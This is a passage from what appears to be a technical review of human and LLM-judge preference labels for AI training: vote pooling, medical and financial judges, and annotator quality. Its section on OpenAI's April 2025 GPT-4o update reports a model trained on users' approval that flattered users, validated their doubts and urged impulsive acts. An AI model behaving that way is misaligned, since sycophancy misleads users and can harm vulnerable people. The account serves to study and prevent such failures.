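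Human labels have the same effect if the developer pools them by majority vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and three people label each of many similar pairs. A then wins 65% of the pairs, which implies a gap of 0.61. With five people per pair, A wins 68%. With 101, it wins about 98%, and the gap is about 3.9. Adding annotators to each pair therefore makes the pooled labels less faithful to the population. Asking one randomly chosen person per pair would preserve the 60/40 split across many pairs.

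In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement among raters when training models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers on gender-related topics, with about three people rating each answer. They then processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to fine-tune seven models with DPO.

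| Ratings used for training | Fall in the models' toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Some of this difference may be due to quantity, since there were 5,475 individual ratings and at most 1,761 pooled ones. But quantity can't explain all of it, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average retains part of the disagreement. If two people rate an answer 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the average is 3 but the majority rating is 2. Using one person's rating gave a weak result, which shows that an unbiased sample can still be too small to train on.

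The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with human experts 85% of the time, to measure the toxicity of the trained models. It is therefore good evidence that majority voting discards useful information, but it did not test whether the trained models served minorities better. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a smaller difference than the one made by the method of pooling ratings.

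Pooling can also discard answers that most people accept. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and let them accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. A majority accepted the answer in position C for 73 prompts, but it would have won only 14 times if the most accepted answer to each prompt were the only one counted.

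The 79% is good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, but only weak evidence that each answer represents a distinct cultural point of view. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct cultural views. For instance, on whether a private company should use Bahasa Melayu, people accepted both a pragmatic answer and one about language and national identity.

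Forcing people to choose between two answers hides disagreement, because a forced choice always produces a winner. Even when the data preserves a 50/50 split, the reward gap between the answers is zero whether people find both good or both unacceptable. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to ask about each answer separately.

### Can a model predict each group's view?

Language models are trained on text from many societies, so a developer could reasonably use one to predict how each group would judge an answer, then weight the predictions by group size. This would produce a 60/40 label without asking anyone.

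Some models have done well at applying norms and values given to them in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol applied cultural norms about as reliably as people did, and the best judges in EVALUESTEER almost always chose correctly when they saw only the relevant values. To replace the people concerned, a model would have to know their views without being given them.

Saakyan and colleagues tested this more directly by asking Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to predict whether most raters in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe, and by fine-tuning two smaller models for the same task. On two datasets, the models beat a baseline that labels everything unsafe. On D3, the only dataset in the experiment with ratings from all four quadrants, they did no better than the baseline for two of the quadrants, and sometimes worse. These were small models, and some of the labels came from as few as three raters,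 so even a perfect predictor would have been marked wrong on some items. A larger model might succeed, but confirming that would require feedback from people in each quadrant.

People within a group disagree, so predicting the group's majority view would not be enough. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha. A model asked to answer as a conservative would have to reproduce the range of conservative opinion. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison in which the preferences of 21 leading models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

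Models predict a person's ratings better when they are given that person's earlier ratings. In PluriHarms, GPT-5 used 100 of a person's ratings to predict the other 50, with an average error of 19.5 points out of 100. The error was 25.6 points when it was given the average ratings of all participants instead. A written summary of the person's values helped GPT-4.1 less than the person's ratings did. Its error was 23.3 points with the summary and 19.6 with the ratings. Simulation can therefore extend a set of human labels, but it works best when it starts with labels from the people being simulated. Models may also help a developer decide whom to ask, since Saakyan and colleagues had some success in training them to flag items that divide the quadrants.

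### Signs that an item depends on whom one asks

Religion, sexuality, authority and national history are sensible topics to check first, as are borderline requests about harm. Within any topic, several signs suggest that a single label will mislead:

- The best answer changes when the developer changes the country, the language or the relationship between the people involved. The judge then needs this information with every comparison.
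- The judge's score changes when somebody translates the answer or removes the country's name, but hardly moves when they alter the custom it describes.
- Annotators still disagree after the developer has clarified the instructions. As Xu and colleagues point out, better guidelines and training reduce mistakes but do not remove genuine differences of opinion. Short written reasons help to separate the two, because somebody who misread the question will usually give a reason that doesn't fit it.
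- Disagreement follows group lines. This is easy to miss in a total: the comment about the Catholic Church offended five of the 13 raters in the two quadrants, so a majority vote would have passed it as safe.
- Annotators accept both answers when they judge each one separately.
- The judge is almost certain about pairs that divide people. A developer with several human labels per pair can find these by comparing the judge's probability for A with the share of people who chose A, and reading the pairs with the largest differences.

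## Professional fields where automated judges miss errors

A medical answer can be fluent, well organised and mostly correct but leave out a warning a doctor would have given. LLM judges have a mixed record at spotting what is wrong or missing in free-form answers, even though current models know a great deal of medicine. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found that four recent models answered 92–96% of a sample of US licensing-exam questions correctly. But picking the right option from a list is easier than finding such problems.

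Most of the evidence comes from medicine and mental health, with a little from finance. Researchers compared automated judges' verdicts with those of professionals or other automated judges, but did not train a model on the verdicts.

### Agreement by type of task

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) collected 49 studies. Agreement between LLM judges and experts fell from 0.82–0.93 for structured documentation to 0.64–0.79 for semi-structured assessments and 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, and elsewhere the review gives a range for diagnostic reasoning that reaches 0.90, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

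A larger review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows the same trend. One judge checked 13,290 statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89%. Each statement is either supported or not, which leaves little room for judgement. Another judge reached 73% on counselling responses, where the criteria are more subjective. The review's median agreement with experts was 83%, and its median Cohen's kappa was 0.78. Those are good figures, but they come from only 13 and 10 studies respectively. In the MedJUDGE review, 13 of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three.

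Good criteria can make a difficult task more like a structured one. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with psychosis. They consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and wrote seven yes/no questions, such as whether the response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two human raters applied the questions to 64 responses from four models and agreed at a kappa of 0.80. Against the raters' consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74.

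The best judge therefore came close to human agreement on a sensitive clinical subject. But the clinicians had already defined a safe response, so the judges only had to recognise one. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study of mental-health responses in which judges and people agreed very little, and suggest that its broad criteria and ten-point scale may have been the cause.

Automated judges may be no worse than individual doctors, even where their agreement with doctors is low. According to the MedJUDGE review, a panel of models on the MedHELM benchmarks had an intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.47 with clinicians, while clinicians had 0.43 with one another. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that 262 physicians helped build, models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

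These results are a serious argument for using judges, but the judges could still be making errors. Suppose each clinician's score is the right score plus some random error. If two clinicians correlate at 0.43, a judge that always gave the right score would correlate with either of them at about $\sqrt{0.43} = 0.66$, because only one of the two scores would then contain error. A panel that correlates with clinicians at 0.47 therefore matches a clinician slightly better than another clinician would, but it is still far from a perfect judge.

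### Overconfident and incomplete answers

If a patient leaves out an important detail, a safe answer points out the omission or asks about it. To test whether automated judges recognise such answers, Afrasyab took 50 HealthBench conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had four models respond. Four judges from four companies then assessed whether each response handled the gap appropriately. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the responses without seeing which model wrote them or the judges' verdicts. The stricter clinician approved 52% and the other 70%.

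| Judge | Responses approved | Compared with stricter clinician | Compared with more lenient clinician | Approved among the 24 the stricter clinician rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points | 12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points | 9 |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 responses, so how much too lenient the judges were depends heavily on which clinician is right.

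The deletions were also crude. By Afrasyab's own count, 14 of the 33 prompts behind these responses were still answerable, and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks where a doctor's caution hardly applies. Restricting the sample to 28 responses to clinical questions with missing information made the judges look worse, as their lead over the majority of human raters grew from 21 to 29 points. However, Afrasyab made that selection alone and was one of the three raters in the majority, so the result needs independent confirmation.

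Omissions are hard to detect for a different reason, because nothing in the text is false. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell complete answers to patients from incomplete ones. Its MedExpert data has 540 answers to 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had noted what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do, and 34% of the answers lacked something that mattered. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training. They used rubrics ranging from a three-point scale to a checklist written for each question.

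The judges did little better than guessing. Their AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.56, and guessing would get 0.5. The biomedical training did not help. On 1,281 HealthBench answers the best AUC was 0.66, but the reference labels there were only partly human, because GPT-4.1 had decided which answers met the physicians' criteria. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers in either dataset, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

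When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one answer to a pregnant user, the clinician flagged the lack of advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of a warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who only needs to reject incomplete answers might accept this mismatch. The mismatch would matter more if a model used the judge's criticism to rewrite the answer, because the clinician's advice would still be missing. None of the three judges was among the strongest models of 2026, so a newer one may do better.

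### Ranking answers to doctors' own questions

Preference labels compare two answers, so head-to-head tests are closest to the work a judge does in training. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and tested answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In 1,156 blind comparisons, 149 practising US physicians judged answers in their own specialty on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

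The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five dimensions. The judges generally agreed about the best system but ordered the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so each tau can be converted into the number of pairs, on average, that a judge put in the same order as the physicians:

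| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

A judge that ranks OpenEvidence first gets at least three pairs right, so neither GPT-5.5 nor the panel can have ranked it first on every dimension. GPT-5.5 also strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. All the judges tended to report larger differences between systems than the physicians did.

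Some of the mismatch probably means little. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so swapping those two is hardly a mistake, and two physicians who saw the same pair agreed only about three-quarters of the time. OpenEvidence's win also warrants caution, because the company supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and just over half the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among those without accounts. But GPT-5.5 was clearly last on every dimension, and a judge that misses this would give a developer misleading labels.

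### Financial and other regulated advice

The evidence on finance shows that judges are inconsistent, but not how often they are wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on answers to 300 queries that sought advice in regulated fields such as finance or asked for automated decisions about people. For comparison, it also tested them on answers to 56 queries about more overt harms, including violence and crime. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. The judges gave yes/no verdicts on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and the presence of warnings.

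The researchers then translated everything into five other languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On the safety criterion, agreement across languages (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.09–0.58 for the advice and 0.37–0.80 for the overt harms. Five of the six judges were more consistent on the overt harms. Alpha could not be calculated for the sixth, GPT-4o-mini, on the advice because it gave every piece of its own advice the same safety verdict in all six languages.

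Raw agreement would have hidden the problem. Command-A, one of the judges, gave the same safety verdict on the advice across languages 98.7% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.09. It almost always chose the same label but was unreliable on the rare exceptions, which are the cases a safety check is meant to catch.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not advise people in regulated fields at all. Better financial knowledge would not resolve this dispute because it is about a norm, and the developer or a regulator has to settle it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not have financial professionals label the answers, so their results cannot show whether a judge would notice a wrong tax rule or an unsuitable investment.

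### Why judges miss errors

Automated judges can mistake similarity to the official answer for correctness. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark the answers of four models. On 743 answers, the judge agreed with medical experts at a kappa of 0.65. The experts agreed with each other at 0.92 on a shared set of questions, after the researchers removed one outlier. In the 74 disagreements that a senior physician reviewed, the judge relied more on overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere, such as mistakes in unnecessary extra material or medical terms that do not exist.

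Without a reference answer, style can also mislead automated judges. Li, Li and colleagues describe judges that reward fluent text despite factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, and treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility.

Leniency is easier to correct, because it partly depends on the instructions. In the same review, a judge for medical education marked generously until its developers told it to be strict. But stricter marking is not necessarily more accurate. On the HealthBench answers, DeLucia and colleagues gave Llama ten worked examples and told it to look actively for omissions. It then caught 68% of the incomplete answers instead of 27%, but it also flagged more of the complete ones and was no better at telling the two apart (its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64).

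Ratings from professionals can show how lenient an automated judge is before it is used at scale. For *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of medical second opinions, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used physicians' ratings of 110 cases to calibrate a judge, which then scored 3,040 reports on 190 other cases.

Judges can also miss errors because they lack context about the patient, since the same recommendation can help one patient and harm another. A discharge summary may seem complete but contradict the patient's medication list or omit a pending laboratory result. Even a strong judge cannot detect these errors if it sees only the summary. None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review examined whether judges had the patient's details or used them properly. Only six of the 134 studies in Li, Li and colleagues' review gave the judge retrieved material such as guidelines or health records.

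A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P_{\text{ind}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p = 0.15$ this gives 6.1% (the MedJUDGE review reports 5.7% because it omits the last term). To allow for shared errors, the review adds $r(p - P_{\text{ind}})$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judges' errors. With $r = 0.6$, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time, so the panel removes only about a quarter of a single judge's errors. The value of 0.6 is an assumption based on a finding that models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, but that agreement rate is not a correlation.

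Afrasyab's data gives a more concrete picture. The four judges approved 17, 16, 12 and 9 of the 24 responses that the stricter clinician rejected. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have approved the same bad response about twice:

$$24 \times \tfrac{17}{24} \times \tfrac{16}{24} \times \tfrac{12}{24} \times \tfrac{9}{24} \approx 2.1$$

They did so eight times. For the more lenient clinician, the same calculation predicts about one such response, but there were five. So the judges shared errors even though they came from four different companies. Measured against the stricter clinician's judgments, requiring all four to approve a response still worked better than requiring a simple majority, but Grok alone did about as well.

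Other panels did better in Li, Li and colleagues' review, where they were among the judges with the highest agreement. A panel of three models reached 90% agreement on lung-cancer care. Like the psychosis study, these tasks had well-defined rubrics, which probably leave fewer errors for the models to share.

### From a wrong verdict to a wrong preference label

The claim that errors in evaluation become errors in training is an inference from these studies. The MedJUDGE review argues that training would reinforce any mistake the judge and the model share, but does not measure this. Only three of the 49 studies it covers used judges to provide a training signal.

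A judge's leniency does no harm if it raises both scores in a pair equally, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between them. Leniency is a problem when it hides a difference between the answers. GPT-5.5 approved 25 of the 26 responses that the stricter clinician approved, and 17 of the 24 that the clinician rejected. If a developer paired responses from these two groups at random, GPT-5.5 would approve both in about 68% of pairs ($\tfrac{25}{26} \times \tfrac{17}{24}$). In those pairs, its verdicts would give no reason to prefer the cautious answer, and length or polish might decide the label. A judge that compares the two answers directly might still notice the difference.

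Earlier experiments outside medicine had mixed results. A less accurate reward model did no visible harm to the model it trained in Lee and colleagues' work on helpful dialogue, but a general reward model did serious damage in Yuan and colleagues' work on cultural norms.

A direct test in medicine could follow Lee and colleagues' design. One group of clinicians would supply the human labels, and a second group would assess the two trained models without knowing which was which. The second group would need to record omissions and unwarranted confidence separately, because clinicians asked only for a general preference might again favour the answer that reads better.

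## Collecting human labels sound enough to serve as a reference

People other than clinicians may also prefer an answer because it reads well. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' approval, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

### What users' approval did to GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and conformity with the Model Spec, its written principles for how models should behave. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

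Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the primary signal gets 80% of the weight and users' ratings get 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, makes the flattering answer win by 0.2 points.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model before release. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against the good test results, and it launched the model.

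The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

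OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused. The A/B test's failure to catch the problem is easier to explain, because the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which mostly capture the same momentary approval as the new training signal. The expert testers had a different standard in mind because they knew the Model Spec well, and it discourages sycophancy.

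### Decide whose judgement counts

A thumbs-up is good evidence that a user liked an answer but weak evidence that the answer was good for them. Before collecting labels, a developer therefore has to decide which quality they should measure and who can judge it. Users can judge whether a tone is pleasant, people who follow a custom can judge whether an answer respects it, and clinicians can judge whether a reply to a suicidal person is safe.

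Clinicians may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked separately and scored the replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which of four models had written each one.

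The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight criteria. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply sets out the chatbot's limits) to 0.295 for active listening, all below the usual minimum of 0.40. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists diverged most on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) and least on ADHD (0.46). That difference is small on a five-point scale, but it is evidence against expecting experts to agree most when the stakes are highest.

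In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. The most lenient looked first for direct harm and was satisfied on boundaries if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Another cared most about whether the reply would lead the person to seek help. The strictest stressed cultural context and wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 for boundaries.

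Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. This is convincing for boundaries, but the evidence is weaker for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same rating again.

Psychiatrists may also disagree less on preference labels than on scores. One who gives nearly every reply a 2 and one who often gives a 4 have different standards, but they may still agree about which of two replies is better. The study did not collect comparisons, so this remains untested.

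Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start and storing it with their ratings. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits a crisis. Deciding which experts to favour is harder for a general chatbot, because its next user may be in danger or merely curious. The researchers add that patients, carers and peer supporters might apply different standards, so hiring only psychiatrists is a choice about whose judgement counts.

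### Write instructions that separate the questions

Better instructions could have narrowed the dispute about boundaries. Annotators could have answered two yes/no questions: does the reply say that it comes from an AI, and does it suggest professional help? The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on both, and the developer could then have decided, with clinical advice, whether to require an explicit reminder. Narrow questions like these worked well for the human raters in Reese and colleagues' study of psychosis.

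When annotators disagree, the developer needs to know whether the instructions are at fault. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement. They studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For each person, they trained a small model to predict which conversations that person would label unsafe, using simple rules about what a conversation contains, such as whether a reply changes the subject. They then compared each person's rules with those of a model trained on safety experts' labels.

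| Cause of disagreement | Example in DICES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user's message was harmful, when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply | Retrain the annotators and check their work |
| Unclear rule | Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user | Rewrite the rule and add examples |
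| Differing values | Millennials objected more than older raters when the chatbot kindly changed the subject with a user who believed the Earth is flat | Decide openly how to take both views into account |

The table lists changing the subject both as an unclear rule and as a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule usually means choosing between values.

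Their method also cannot show why a rater chose a label. A rater who misread the task would produce the same labels as one who believes that a chatbot should never stay friendly with an abusive user. The developer can check by explaining the task again and repeating the item. If the label changes, the rater had probably misread the task. If several raters agree after the developer rewrites a rule, the old wording was unclear, although they may be following the new rule without approving of it.

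Few people can foresee all the unclear cases, so instructions improve when their writers work from real examples. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo did this for a related task, deciding what a sentence implies about its speaker. The original instructions were broad, but what a sentence implies can vary by country. A mention of driving suggests an adult only where teenagers don't drive. The researchers had GPT-4o look for patterns in up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per language, and language experts turned the useful patterns into new guidelines. Annotators flagged borderline sentences such as "I was vegetarian 10 years ago", and the team added rulings on them.

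The new guidelines changed some labels drastically. For the speaker's gender, old and new labels agreed at a kappa above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The researchers chose many of the sentences because a model disagreed with the old labels, so these figures overstate the change across the whole dataset. Since only one annotator relabelled each language, the study doesn't show whether the new guidelines make different people agree.

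### Train and test the annotators

Annotators should practise on examples outside the reference set and discuss where their answers differ. Jafari and colleagues warn against continuing these discussions until everyone agrees, because the labels may then measure group conformity instead of each expert's own judgement.

Test questions mixed into the work catch annotators who have misunderstood the task or stopped reading. These questions should have obvious answers, since a test built from contested items would remove annotators who hold the minority view. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, chose theirs by giving a trial batch to a separate group and keeping items on which nearly everyone agreed, such as 13 or 14 people out of 15. Annotators in the main study failed 11.6% of these checks.

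### Collect independent labels, with reasons

One way to try to save effort is to show annotators a model's answer and ask them to correct it. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about Covid vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw labels proposed by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

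Without suggestions, the crowdworkers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling the crowdworkers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase. They felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

The suggestions changed the findings too. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 of 200 excerpts when people worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels. They also raised GPT-4's F1 score, which combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its own labels are correct, from 0.47 against the independent labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones. A developer who tests an LLM judge on labels that people made with its help will overestimate the judge in the same way.

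GPT-4 may simply have helped people notice themes they had missed. The study can't rule this out, because such themes have no independent correct answer, but two experiments on tasks with known answers make it less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, they still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

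*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares different kinds of help for raters. When the model was wrong, seeing its verdict, evidence and reasoning cut raters' odds of labeling correctly by about half. Seeing its verdict with a confidence score cut the odds by about 30%. Help that left out the verdict had no statistically significant effect, so a developer who wants to help raters could give them source documents without the model's verdict.

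The surest way to keep a model from influencing human labels is to have people label each item before they see any model output. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when chatbots should apply a user's remembered preferences, researchers shuffled the items and hid the original labels and all automated verdicts from two annotators. Both annotators chose the original label for 180 of 200 pairs and the opposite label for 16. They might have accepted some of those 16 original labels if they had seen them first.

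Using the model after people have labelled the items also needs care. At Duolingo, annotators judged independently, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the items where they disagreed with the model. If experts review only such items, every correction moves the labels towards the model's, and errors shared by people and the model go unnoticed. Gao and colleagues also audited randomly chosen items, which can catch shared errors.

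Asking annotators to write short reasons for their labels makes later review easier, but it takes time, and people cannot always explain accurately how they reached a decision. A developer can limit the time spent by asking for a sentence or two only on a sample of items and on any item that an annotator finds difficult.

### When annotators hand the task to a model

Asking crowdworkers for written reasons may also tempt them to use a language model, which can write the reasons in seconds. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but some respondents may have missed it in their own data. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that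 30–40% of crowdworkers use models to produce text, and 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted doing so for open questions.

These figures concern written answers, and the rate may differ when annotators only click on the better of two answers. But even a moderate rate would distort a reference set. If 30% of annotators secretly copy an LLM judge's answers, and the rest work independently and agree with the judge 70% of the time, measured agreement is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$, which makes the judge appear nine percentage points better than it is.

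The usual safeguards against workers using models are weak. Of the researchers who had noticed model use and taken precautions, about two thirds had warned workers against it and a third had disabled copy and paste. Workers can easily ignore a warning, and they can get around the technical barriers with a second device. The most common signs of model use were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work. But detection software is unreliable, and rejecting work on such evidence may be unfair.

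Velutharambath and colleagues suggest collecting the most important labels in supervised sessions or from a small in-house group. Fair pay and short, interesting tasks also reduce the incentive to cheat. These measures are affordable for a reference set because it is small.

Preference labels have no writing style that could reveal copying from a model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead check whether annotators still agree with one another once the model's answer is taken into account. Imagine 100 pairs for which the model prefers A, and two annotators who each choose B on 20 of them. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose B on about four pairs. If they both choose B on 15, they have probably both seen something that the model missed. An annotator who copies the model, perhaps with a few random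 changes, will not show this extra agreement.

The method doesn't require correct answers, but it does require labels from models like those the annotators might be using. It could also give a low score to an honest person with unusual views, so the developer should talk to low-scoring annotators before deleting their labels.

### Repeat some items

Even an attentive annotator who works alone may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, draws on sixty years of research into surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, and that many people answered without having an opinion.

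Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types. Some express a genuine preference. Some come from people who have no preference but must choose. Others express a preference formed on the spot, which depends on what the annotator happens to notice, and some result from a faulty question or a careless reading. To tell these apart, the researchers propose four checks:

- Repeat an item after some time. A person with a settled preference should give a similar answer.
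- Reword the item without changing its meaning.
- Reverse the order of the two answers.
- Ask about different cases that involve the same value, and see whether the person's answers fit together.

None of these checks detects an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "comforting". Finding such differences requires interviewing annotators or comparing how groups of them answer.

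The researchers applied the first two checks to PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use 100-point scales. One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

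These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% by more than 30. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of 44 inconsistencies (57%) on identical PRISM items to people having no real preference. They selected those 44 cases because the ratings differed, so the 57% is not an estimate for preference data in general.

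Scores on a 100-point scale vary more easily than choices between two answers, but choices vary too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. We would expect about that rate if each person picked their favoured answer 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

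Such inconsistency may harm a reward model if it skews the labels in one direction. If people with no preference choose at random, their labels split evenly, which wastes money but teaches the model nothing false. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency does skew the labels. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

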